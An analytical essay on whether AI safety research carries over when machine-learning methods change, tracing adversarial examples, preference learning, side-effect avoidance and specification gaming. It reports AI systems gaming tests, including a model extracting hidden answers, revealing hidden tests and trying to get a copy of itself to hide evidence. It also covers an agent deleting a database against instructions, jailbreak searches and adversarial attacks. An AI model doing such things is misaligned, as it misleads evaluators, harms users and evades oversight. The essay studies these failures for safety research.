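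so each layer needs only the result from the layer after it. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method widely known in 1986. It requires functions that can be differentiated and very little else.

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes. A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image, on the assumption that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. Reusing the weights leaves far fewer of them to learn.

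During the 1990s many researchers turned to kernel methods, above all the support vector machine, which Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik described in 1995. A kernel $k(x_i, x)$ measures how similar two inputs are. The machine classifies a new input $x$ by comparing it with training examples $x_i$, whose labels $y_i$ are $+1$ or $-1$:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, y_i\, k(x_i, x) + b.$$

Training a kernel method reliably finds the best weights $\alpha_i$, whereas training a neural network can produce poor ones. Kernel methods also performed very well on a standard set of handwritten digits, where a support vector machine misread 0.56% by 2002, compared with 0.8% for LeCun's 1998 network. For photographs, researchers usually gave the classifier hand-designed features such as SIFT, from 1999, which describes a patch of an image by the directions in which its brightness changes.

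Neural networks returned to the lead in 2012, in an annual contest to recognise objects in photographs from ImageNet, a database with about 1.2 million labelled training images. Given five guesses per photograph, a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton missed the right label in 15.3% of cases, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed features. One advantage of the network was that it could use so much data. A standard kernel machine compares every training example with every other, or 1.44 trillion comparisons for 1.2 million images. Researchers had found shortcuts, but a network only has to go through the images one after another, which cheap graphics chips did well.

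By 2017 the leading image classifiers used both backpropagation and convolution, so both pass the five-year test. SIFT fails it. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) describes features like SIFT as "discarded". That is true of image recognition, but programs that reconstruct 3D scenes from photographs kept using SIFT.

The five-year test gives a different result if it starts in 1995. By 2000 convolutional networks were marginal in vision research, even though banks were using LeCun's to read cheques. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 26 researchers in natural language processing. Some complained that funders had neglected ideas that didn't score well immediately, and the paper links this to a downturn in neural network research that lasted until 2011. Anyone who applied the test in 2000 would have dismissed one of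 the most important ideas in the subject, though they would have been right about the next ten years. A safety technique that had to wait that long for suitable hardware would not help a team that needed it immediately.

Convolution has also become less dominant since then. In 2020, Google researchers showed that a transformer that splits images into patches could match the best convolutional networks when trained on enough data.

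### Temporal-difference learning kept its rule and lost its guarantees

Sutton published temporal-difference learning in 1988. An agent keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the total reward it can expect from each situation $s$. When it moves to situation $s'$ and receives a reward $r$, it calculates the error in its earlier estimate,

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. It then adds a small multiple of $\delta$ to $V(s)$. A chess player does something similar when she realises after one move that her position was worse than she thought, without waiting to lose the game.

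In the simplest version the agent stores $V$ in a table with one entry per situation. Backgammon has around $10^{20}$ positions, too many for any table. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM replaced the table with a neural network and used the same error to adjust the network's weights $\theta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta V_\theta(s).$$

His program, TD-Gammon, played almost as well as the best human players. In 2015 DeepMind reported that a deep network trained with a related rule had reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 Atari games.

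The rule carried over to deep networks, but its mathematical guarantees did not. Researchers had proved that the method finds the right values when they are stored in a table or approximated in some simple ways. Those proofs don't cover deep networks, whose estimates can grow without limit. DeepMind's engineers kept training stable by replaying stored experiences in random order and by calculating the target from an older copy of the network. Agent foundations could lose its guarantees in a similar way, since people may keep using a theoretical idea after the conditions that made it safe no longer hold.

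DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, another descendant, also learned to estimate the value of a position, but its engineers dropped the rule and trained the estimate directly on who won each game.

### Machine translation changed its method in about two years

A phrase-based translation system has a huge table of short phrases and their possible translations. It searches for the combination with the highest score, which is a weighted sum of features:

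$$\text{score}(e, f) = \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(e, f).$$

Here $e$ is the original sentence and $f$ is a candidate translation. One feature might be how often a translation of a phrase occurs in the training data, and another might be how natural the result sounds. Engineers spent years inventing features. In 2005 Franz Och of Google showed an audience of researchers that his system kept improving as he trained it on more text, up to well over a trillion words. The audience was dismayed, and *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) compares their reaction to the one that followed ChatGPT.

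Researchers mostly judged these systems by BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002. BLEU compares a translation with one that a person has written:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\, e^{\,1-r/c}\right)\,(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}.$$

Each $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the machine's translation that also occur in the human one. The first factor penalises a translation whose length $c$ is less than the human translation's length $r$. Papers usually report the result multiplied by 100.

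Neural networks first entered machine translation as parts of the older systems. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) describes a network that scored pairs of phrases within a phrase-based system. A few months later, *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) described a system without phrases, in which one network processed the whole sentence and another produced the translation. This system scored 34.8 on a standard English–French test, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based baseline and 37.0 for the best system of that year. By 2016 Google's neural system had reached 41.16, according to the survey *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017).

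People who read the translations also judged the neural systems to be better. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that the neural system made roughly 60% fewer errors than the company's phrase-based system on several popular language pairs, and Google switched to it that year. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017) reports that neural systems beat phrase-based ones at the field's annual contest in eight of the nine language directions they entered.

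Research on the old method quickly faded, and phrase tables and the hybrids disappeared. According to Saphra and colleagues, years of work on adding syntax and meaning to phrase-based systems left no lasting inventions. By contrast, researchers in 2013 revived an idea that others had proposed in 1997, pairing a network that reads with a network that writes.

Sutskever and his co-authors nevertheless reused a great deal from earlier machine translation research. They trained on 12 million translated sentence pairs that others had collected, generated translations with beam search, an existing search procedure, and reported BLEU scores on an existing test. They could reuse the data and the test because both work for any system that turns one sentence into another.

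#### Findings about the old systems were less reliable

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a phrase-based system and a neural system on the same English–Spanish data, starting with 1/1024 of it and doubling the amount until they had used all 386 million words. The phrase-based system's BLEU score rose from 16.4 to 28.4, an average of 1.2 points per doubling. The neural system's score rose from 1.6 to 31.1, an average of nearly 3 points per doubling. More data helped both, but someone who knew only the phrase-based system would have badly misjudged how much data the neural one needed.

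Phrase-based and neural translation systems also failed differently on unfamiliar material. Koehn and Knowles gave systems trained on other kinds of text a German film subtitle meaning "Look around you." A phrase-based system trained on medical documents left German words in its output, so a reader could see that something was wrong. A neural system trained on the Koran wrote "Take heed of your own souls," which is fluent English but unrelated to the original. A check for untranslated words would have caught only the first failure. Users of a new kind of AI could lose familiar warning signs in the same way.

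#### BLEU stayed in use, which is different from staying accurate

*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020. The BLEU metric appeared in 98.8% of them, and its share stayed nearly constant while the field changed its method. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) found BLEU in 341 of 345 more recent papers. Only 10.4% of those used COMET, the most popular of the newer metrics based on neural networks.

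BLEU was accurate enough to show that neural translation was better than earlier methods, and human judges reached the same conclusion. It is much worse at ranking good systems against each other. In a 2020 contest for translation from Japanese to English, one system led another by 1.1 BLEU points, which most papers would treat as clear proof that it was better, but human judges preferred the other system. Google's researchers also found that training directly for a higher BLEU score raised the score without improving human ratings of the translations.

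Some good habits declined around the time the method changed. Marie and colleagues found that 65% of papers in 2011 tested whether a difference in scores could be due to chance, but that share fell sharply after 2016. Copying scores from earlier papers was rare before 2015, but nearly 40% of papers did it by 2019 and 2020. The new method may not have caused either trend, but researchers can evidently keep using a metric without the care that made it informative.

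### Pretrained models removed some problems altogether

Translation was still a problem after 2016, but the next change in language research removed some of the problems that people had been working on. Google released BERT, an early pretrained transformer, in 2018. OpenAI's GPT-3 followed in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers about this period. Chris Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled trying GPT-3 on his former students' dissertation topics and thinking that he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Thomas McCoy of Yale said that rivals often make a single project pointless, but that ChatGPT did this to entire types of research.

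Christopher Potts of Stanford used to work on sentiment classification, deciding whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative emotion. He said such questions had seemed central and are now peripheral. The work lost its importance largely because general models could do the task. Research on honesty training would lose its value in the same way, and without cause for regret, if a new kind of AI turned out to be reliably honest without special training.

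Some of those interviewed saw more continuity. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen pointed out that since at least 2013 the basic idea had been to learn from a lot of text in the hope that this would help with something else. McCoy noted that researchers still create a dataset, apply a neural network to it and see what happens, only on a much larger scale. They are right, but ideas this general would survive almost any change of method. The name "language model" has also lasted, and *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (2024) studies how its meaning changed. The language model in Och's system counted short sequences of words, and that software did not survive the arrival of neural translation.

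Problems with human judgment have lasted in a stronger sense. In 2011, translation researchers worried that their systems sacrificed accuracy for fluency. Saphra and colleagues describe the same fault in LLMs and trace it partly to people preferring fluent answers even when they are less accurate. Contest organisers had also found that pairwise comparisons of translations by people often don't produce a consistent ranking, and RLHF depends on the same kind of comparison. These findings lasted because they are about human judges, who did not change when the methods did.

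### Sorting the cases by product

The table applies the five-year rule, counting from 2012 for vision, 2015 for temporal-difference learning, 2016 for translation and 2018 for language processing.

| Product | Survived | Did not survive |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Recognising objects; translating text | Sentiment classification as a central question |
| Data | ImageNet; collections of translated sentences | Some training sets made for a single language task |
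| Metric | BLEU | Language benchmarks on which new models soon got near-perfect scores |
| Algorithm | Backpropagation; convolution; beam search; temporal-difference learning | Kernel machines in image recognition |
| Engineered component | None of the main ones | SIFT in image recognition; phrase tables; syntactic features |
| Skill | Designing fair comparisons between systems | Designing features by hand |

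What a research product depended on predicts its survival better than what type of product it was. Engineered components did worst, but some algorithms survived and others didn't, and a metric can fall out of use because systems score too well on it. Translated sentences depend on human languages and backpropagation depends on calculus, whereas a phrase table depends on a system that translates phrase by phrase.

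Judged this way, the five-year team's finished sparse autoencoder looks a lot like a phrase table, because it is specific to one network. The experiment in which an auditor searches for a planted fault seems more like the translation contest, which could continue because old and new systems did the same job. An agent that learns from cameras and acts over months would not do the same job as a chatbot, so a test built around conversations might be less likely to survive than BLEU was.

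### Sutton's explanation of what dies

The rule in Sutton's essay, that scalable methods overtake built-in human knowledge, could explain many of these losses. He adds that such knowledge helps at first but later gets in the way. In 1997 a chess computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

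The rule explains what happened to SIFT and to syntactic features in translation well. It doesn't explain why kernel methods lost in vision, since a support vector machine is a general learning method that builds in little knowledge of any subject. Nor does it explain why phrase-based translation lost, because that method had itself succeeded through scale when Och presented it. The statistical models that won in speech recognition also lost later to deep learning. Convolution, which builds in an assumption about images, outlasted many methods that assume less.

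Sutton could answer that these losing methods made worse use of computing power than the winners. That is probably right, but it is hard to know beforehand which methods will use it best. Saphra and colleagues attribute part of the winners' success to hardware. Around the time phrase-based systems were at their best, manufacturers were finding it harder to make single processors faster and turned to chips that do many calculations at once, which suit neural networks. With different chips, another method might have scaled best and would now be called general.

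His argument is also about what makes a system capable. It explains why companies abandon a component when something else performs better, but it has little bearing on tests, data or ways of supervising a system, which are most of what alignment researchers would hope to keep. It applies more directly to safety measures that make a system worse at its job, because a developer who switches methods to gain performance has the same reason to drop those measures.

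### The research that nobody remembers

All these cases are famous, which makes survival look more common than it is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pieces of work survive. If people later remember all 20 but only 10 of the others, two thirds of the work they remember will have survived, although the true rate is 2%.

Marie and colleagues counted at least 108 metrics that researchers proposed between 2010 and 2020 and claimed were better than BLEU. About 96 of these never appeared in another translation paper at the main conferences, and only two appeared in more than two papers. Some were too new to have caught on. Even so, BLEU is a very unusual metric, so its survival is weak evidence that metrics in general survive a change of method.

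But most of the 108 would have failed with or without neural networks. The transfer fraction concerns only the loss that the change itself causes, which is roughly

$$t \approx \frac{\text{chance of being useful if the method changes}}{\text{chance of being useful if it doesn't}}.$$

If 2% of new metrics catch on in quiet times and 1% would do so across a change of method, $t$ is 0.5, even though 99% fail to catch on in the second case. Nobody knows which metrics would have caught on if translation had stayed phrase-based, so we can't get the denominator of $t$ from the history. *Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (2021) includes a diagram of value flowing from old methods to new ones between 2012 and 2021, but it sets the size of each flow by a formula. If $N$ tasks left a method, each carried away $100/(N+1)$ points. The diagram therefore shows which tasks moved, but not how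 much earlier work was still useful afterwards.

Evidence about skills has a similar bias, because people who gave up are harder to find. Philipp Koehn helped to introduce phrase-based translation in 2003, compared it with neural translation in 2017, and co-wrote the contest's 2025 results, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025). His career shows that a person can keep working through two changes of method, but not how often people do. Gururaja and colleagues interviewed only people with at least three publications, and acknowledge that they heard from those who succeeded and stayed.

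How much appears to survive also depends on which cases are chosen. Vision and translation had agreed tasks and public scores, so their data and tests were easy to carry over to new methods. Much less probably survived from the expert systems of the 1980s, in which programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge as thousands of rules.

Alignment researchers can avoid some of these traps because their change of method, if it comes, is still ahead. They could list everything they produce in a year, including the failures, and record which items they expect to work on a system that learns without imitation, and how soon. If such a system arrives, they can check the whole list against what happened.

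## Safety research that has already crossed a change of method

Researchers once studied evasion in spam filters, side effects in hand-written planners and cheating in game-playing programs, and other researchers now study the same problems in LLMs. These cases are well known, so the selection effect that makes BLEU look typical applies to them too. But their histories are detailed enough to consider each problem separately from its findings, remedies and researchers, because the problem may carry over when they do not.

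### Adversarial examples

Many spam filters of the early 2000s were linear classifiers. Such a filter gives each word a weight $w_i$, positive if the word is common in spam and negative if it is common in ordinary email. It then adds up the weights of the words in a message:

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if word $i$ occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The filter blocks the message if the total is above zero. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues showed that a spammer could beat such a filter with a few changes, and Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek soon extended the work. The spammer misspells the words with the largest positive weights and adds some with large negative ones, and people can still read the message. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the study of adversarial examples from this work. They belonged to the field before deep learning took over, so they have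 an interest in showing that it came first, but the dates support them.

Most deep learning researchers date the study of adversarial examples from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues were trying to find out what image networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the network's classification. They expected something meaningful, such as a different background or shape, but the changes were almost invisible. In the same year, Biggio and colleagues, who had been looking for ways to get past malware detectors, published a similar attack on neural networks and support vector machines.

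Ian Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation in 2014 that covers both spam filters and image networks. If an attacker can change every input by at most $\varepsilon$, the most they can shift a linear score is

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

A small colour photograph contains about 150,000 numbers. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is also 0.01, the attacker can shift the score by 15. With ten inputs the shift would be only 0.001. Image networks are not linear, but Goodfellow argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. Other researchers have since proposed different explanations, so the cause is less certain than the weakness itself.

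LLMs are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs. In 2023, researchers showed that an automated search could find text that makes an LLM comply with requests its developers had trained it to refuse. Text found using models with public weights often also worked on commercial models. Biggio and his colleagues had reported the same kind of transfer in 2013, when they built attacks on a substitute classifier and used them on the real one.

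KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did, is the case closest to the successors that David Silver has in mind. In 2022 and 2023, researchers trained an opponent to look for its weaknesses. This opponent won over 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into blunders, not by playing well. People could learn the trick and win with it too. Because the weakness also occurs in an agent that never imitated anyone, it is a good candidate for a problem that will outlast LLMs.

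#### An old attack that made a new system look safe

In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files using a nonlinear support vector machine. Their most aggressive attack on it succeeded for only 0.025% of malicious files, and they suggested that the nonlinear method made the detector robust. Biggio and Roli point out that this attack was suited to linear classifiers. Also in 2013, Biggio's group published an attack that works on nonlinear classifiers. It follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input lowers the classifier's score fastest. Šrndić and Laskov later used this attack to show that detectors like theirs were vulnerable.

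Nonlinear classifiers had the same problem as linear ones, but the test for it no longer worked, and people who relied on the test drew the wrong conclusion about the new method. The five-year team could make the same mistake if it trusted a low sycophancy score from a new kind of agent.

#### The remedies stayed partial

Dalvi and colleagues also proposed a defence in 2004, which was to simulate attacks and retrain the filter on them. The main defence for deep networks, adversarial training, uses the same idea. Developers choose the weights $\theta$ that minimise the loss under the worst change $\delta$ an attacker is allowed to make:

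$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right].$$

In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues tested adversarial training on a standard set of small photographs. An ordinary network classified 95% of them correctly, but only about 4% when an attacker could alter them slightly. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 46% but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs to 87%. By 2024 the best defences on this test reached about 74% under attack. That is real progress, but the pictures are tiny and the attacker may change them only within a fixed limit. Retraining KataGo against the attacks that beat it had similarly limited success, stopping those attacks but not new ones.

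Another defence did worse when the method changed. A classifier can refuse to answer when an input is too unlike its training examples. Biggio and his colleagues tried this on iCub, a humanoid robot whose vision system used a deep network to turn pictures into features and a support vector machine to sort those features into 28 kinds of object. This worked only against small changes to the pictures. With larger changes, the network gave a picture of laundry detergent nearly the same features as a cup, though a person would still see nothing like a cup. The defence measured similarity by these features, so the deep network that produced them was now the weak point.

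Much of the knowledge about earlier classifiers reached deep learning late. Biggio and Roli complain that researchers on deep networks rediscovered several known findings, including the use of substitute classifiers. Distillation, a well-known defence for deep networks, failed against an attack that used a substitute, an idea Biggio's group had already published. The two literatures have since become connected. *When AI reviews science* (2026), a paper on AI systems that referee scientific work, cites both the early research on evasion and the research on deep networks. Alignment research could face a similar delay. A finding about LLMs could apply to a new kind of AI but be of no use at first, because the people building that AI come from a different field and haven't read it.

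### Learning from human preferences

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents for tasks whose goal nobody can write down as a reward function, such as scrambling an egg. Their agents controlled simulated robots or played Atari games and began with random behaviour. A person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model, $\hat r$, learned to predict these choices on the assumption that the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

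$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards that $\hat r$ assigns to the two clips. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way. While the agent trained on these predicted rewards, people went on comparing clips of its latest behaviour.

This took surprisingly little feedback. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari agents got 5,500 comparisons per game and had mixed results. On Q*bert the agent never got past the first level with human feedback. On the racing game Enduro it did better than an agent trained on the game's score, because people gave it credit for getting closer to other cars before it could overtake them. Human raters spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each experiment they took part in. The researchers also taught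 a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, although they did not know how to write a reward function for a backflip.

Preference learning has already carried over to a new method once. Around 2012, Riad Akrour, Aaron Wilson and others trained agents on human or simulated preferences, but they assumed that the reward was a simple function of hand-designed features. Christiano and colleagues kept the basic approach and much of Wilson's way of asking for comparisons, but replaced the hand-designed features with deep networks.

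The next change was from games to language. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes agents that first imitated human players and then improved through preferences, partly because an agent that only imitates can't do much better than the people it copies. LLM developers now train models in the same order. In 2020 OpenAI researchers collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained a language model on them. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned from examples. Two years later OpenAI used the method to train InstructGPT to follow instructions, and ChatGPT followed within a year. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT's 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

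The formula for comparisons hardly changed. If the clip is an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the same equation gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}},$$

which is what developers still use to train reward models. Some of them now train the LLM on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model, and many have other AI systems make some of the comparisons. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has also taken over part of the work. But preference training is still a normal stage in making an assistant, for the purpose it had in 2017, so it passes the five-year test easily. Some of the people crossed over too. Dario Amodei, one of the paper's authors, went on to lead Anthropic, and Jan Leike went on to lead alignment research at OpenAI and then there.

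#### Could preference learning cross back?

RLHF mostly selects good behaviour that an LLM already shows, but the agents trained this way in 2017 had never imitated anyone and had no good behaviour to select. They learned because people could reward tiny improvements. In a pair of two-second clips of a robot flailing, one is usually a little closer to a backflip, and after people have made hundreds of such choices, the robot can do one. So preference training can build behaviour from nothing, at least when a person can tell from such short clips whether the behaviour is improving. Honesty would be far harder to build this way, because two seconds of an agent's behaviour may look the same whether it is honest or not.

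The same experiments also support Byrnes's worry about strong optimisation. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of what people wanted, and the agents exploited what it missed. One agent learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training mostly solved this. LLM developers get some of their protection from a penalty for drifting away from a model that already behaves reasonably. The 2017 agents had no such model to stay close to, and neither would an agent of the kind Silver proposes. Its developers could reuse the comparisons, the reward model and the practice of updating it during training, but they would have to notice each flaw in the reward model before the agent exploited it in a way that couldn't be undone.

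### Avoiding side effects

Long before anyone trained an LLM, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni worried about machines that do what people ask but cause other damage in the process. Their 1994 paper, *The First Law of Robotics*, describes a robot that fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller on a busy highway, and a program that frees up disk space by deleting files its user can't replace.

They wrote rules for symbolic planners, programs that choose a sequence of actions by reasoning about a written description of what each action does. The stricter rule is called *dont-disturb*. Let $W_0$ describe the world at the start and $W_j$ the world after the planner's $j$th action. The plan obeys dont-disturb$(C)$ if, for every step $j$ and every object that $C$ could apply to,

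$$\text{if } C \text{ is true in } W_0, \text{ then } C \text{ is true in } W_j.$$

For the disk-space program, $C$ could be the condition that a file either still exists or has a backup on tape. Before the planner adds a delete command to its plan, it checks the command's effects against $C$ and finds that deleting the file would violate $C$ unless there is a backup. It can then plan to make the backup first. If it can't make one, it must look for another way to free up space, and if there is none, it must refuse the request.

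A weaker rule, *restore*, applies only when the plan has finished. A program may uncompress old mail to search it if it compresses it again afterwards. If restoring something conflicts with the user's request, the request wins, whereas dont-disturb overrides the user. The rules are relative to the state of the world when the agent received its command, so the agent doesn't have to repair earlier damage. This also means two dont-disturb rules can never contradict each other, since an agent can always obey both by changing nothing.

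The planner could check these rules quickly, but only under strong assumptions. It had to know everything relevant about the world, nobody else could change anything, and someone had to list every effect of every action. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that these assumptions were strong and asked how to weaken them. They also left open how much damage is acceptable when some is unavoidable.

The problem came back in 2016 in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research agenda by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, this time for systems that learn. Their robot gets a reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase because the vase is in the way and the reward doesn't mention it. They suggested penalising the robot for its effect on the surroundings. Later researchers worked this out in several ways, most of which fit the pattern

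$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $d$ measures how much worse the current state $s_t$ is than some baseline state $b_t$. One version of $d$ counts how many situations the agent can no longer bring about. Breaking a vase scores badly because nobody can unbreak it, while moving a chair costs almost nothing.

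Weld and Etzioni used the world's starting state as their baseline, which works if nobody else acts. But in a house with people in it, an agent using that baseline has a reason to undo what they do, such as by taking a meal away from someone who has begun to eat it. Many later proposals therefore compare the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The difficulty of choosing a baseline carried over, but that isn't evidence that anyone borrowed it from the 1994 paper, because anyone trying to define damage has to compare the world with something.

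The 1994 technique doesn't appear in the best-known later proposals. It needs a list of what every action does, and a neural network trained by trial and error doesn't come with one. The proposals after 2016 use a penalty that an agent can trade against its reward, instead of a logical test that a plan passes or fails. They therefore give up the guarantee that Weld and Etzioni cared about most, that the agent would refuse rather than delete the file.

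LLM agents have since caused the kind of harm described in the original example. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after being told not to change anything. Developers now often restrict such agents with fixed rules that block dangerous commands or make the agent ask first. These rules are closer to dont-disturb than to the penalties of 2016, because they forbid things outright and override the task. They are also weaker, because a rule that checks for certain commands can't account for everything those commands will do. An LLM can often predict that a user would miss a file, which no planner in 1994 could do without being told. This helps when the harm would come from not knowing what people value, but the Replit agent already had an explicit instruction.

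### Specification gaming

The oldest well-known case of a program that exploited its own scoring comes from symbolic AI. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko invented rules of thumb and scored each one by how useful it had been. One rule got a high score by adding itself to the list of creators of other rules' discoveries. In 1994 Karl Sims used simulated evolution to design virtual creatures that could move quickly, and some grew tall and fell over. In 2013 Tom Murphy wrote a program that learned to play Nintendo games from a recording, and when it was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game forever.

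Reinforcement learning produced many more examples of systems that scored well without doing what their designers intended. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that also awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher than people usually did. These systems all learned and worked differently, so a further change of method is unlikely to end this kind of failure.

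LLM agents now cheat on software tasks. METR measures an AI's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or doing something the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests.

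Everything then depends on how the evaluators count the cheating:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's normal method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. Excluding attempts where the model cheated removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before METR could publish it, though METR says the review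 didn't change its conclusions.

Developers and governments want these tests to establish how capable a leading AI system is, and cheating makes that hard to know. In CoastRunners, cheating made a score misleading about one boat. Much as with the boat, the remedy is for someone to study what the system did, decide that it doesn't count, and close the loophole.

But the explanation has changed. The boat had no way to learn that the game was about racing, and Eurisko and Sims's creatures had no way to learn what their designers meant. People attributed these failures to designers misstating the goal, and the natural remedy was to state it better. GPT-5.6 Sol can understand instructions, but it did some things that its tasks disallowed. Stating the goal more fully may reduce such cheating, but it can't fully solve the problem in a system that ignores some of its instructions. Byrnes expects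 the older kind of failure, in which a system pursues the goal exactly as stated, to return in agents whose goals come from reward functions written in code. If he is right, the team will need remedies for both kinds of failure.

METR takes some comfort from how open the cheating was. OpenAI doesn't train against the model's written reasoning, and it monitors its own use of the model closely and shared the incidents it found. METR reasons that if these methods catch cheating, they would probably catch something worse. By the same argument, a sudden improvement would be hard to interpret, because a later model that cheats much less may be better behaved or may have learned to avoid detection. METR notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Concealment is a new difficulty within an old problem. It wasn't a concern with the boat in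 CoastRunners, and forty years of examples offer little help with it.

### Early work on a design that did not arrive

In all four of these cases the problem survived. Such cases are easier to find than research that led nowhere, but one early attempt at alignment is well documented because its author later became famous. The nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) sets out to describe how to build an AI that would remain benevolent as it became far more intelligent than people. Its preface refers to guidelines with design features that developers might soon need for "forward compatibility", so Yudkowsky was already thinking about carry-over.

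He expected a seed AI, a human-written program that would then improve its own code. His theory of how such a program would think came from a companion paper. The part on design describes how the AI should represent its goals, how programmers could correct them by making statements that the AI would treat as evidence, and how the AI should keep its goals intact when it rewrote itself. According to a summary on the Alignment Forum, also titled *Creating Friendly AI*, the book concerns the design of goal systems, not of the intelligence itself. The book is therefore less tied to one kind of AI than it might seem, but it still assumes an AI with an identifiable goal system that programmers can design. Developers don't write an LLM's goals into an identifiable part of the program, and the same would be true of most of its proposed successors.

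In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky replaced his earlier account of what a friendly AI should aim for. He joked that the new text would not go out of date until late June, then added that it had done so in two days. He later told visitors to his homepage to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he described his younger self as someone who responded to each challenge by finding new reasons for the plan he already had.

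The book's statements of the problem have held up much better than its design. It describes an AI that turns the solar system into computer hardware to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem, and alignment researchers still use examples like this one. It also discusses wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own measure of success, much as Eurisko's rule did. Its requirement that a good AI not need explicit instructions for every situation is roughly what people now expect of an assistant. Most of the book is about its proposed solutions, but the parts that describe the problems would still have been a reasonable introduction to the field fifteen years later.

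### Did MIRI bet against deep learning?

Critics sometimes hold this history against MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded. One argued on LessWrong that MIRI had bet heavily against neural networks and lost badly. A MIRI employee agreed that MIRI had made a bet, in two senses. First, Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that neural networks would matter so much. He had expected something that was neither a neural network nor old-fashioned symbolic AI to reach milestones such as mastering Go. Second, MIRI thought that people could not align deep learning systems in time, so it tried to find kinds of AI that would be easier to align. It expected this to fail but thought it was worth trying.

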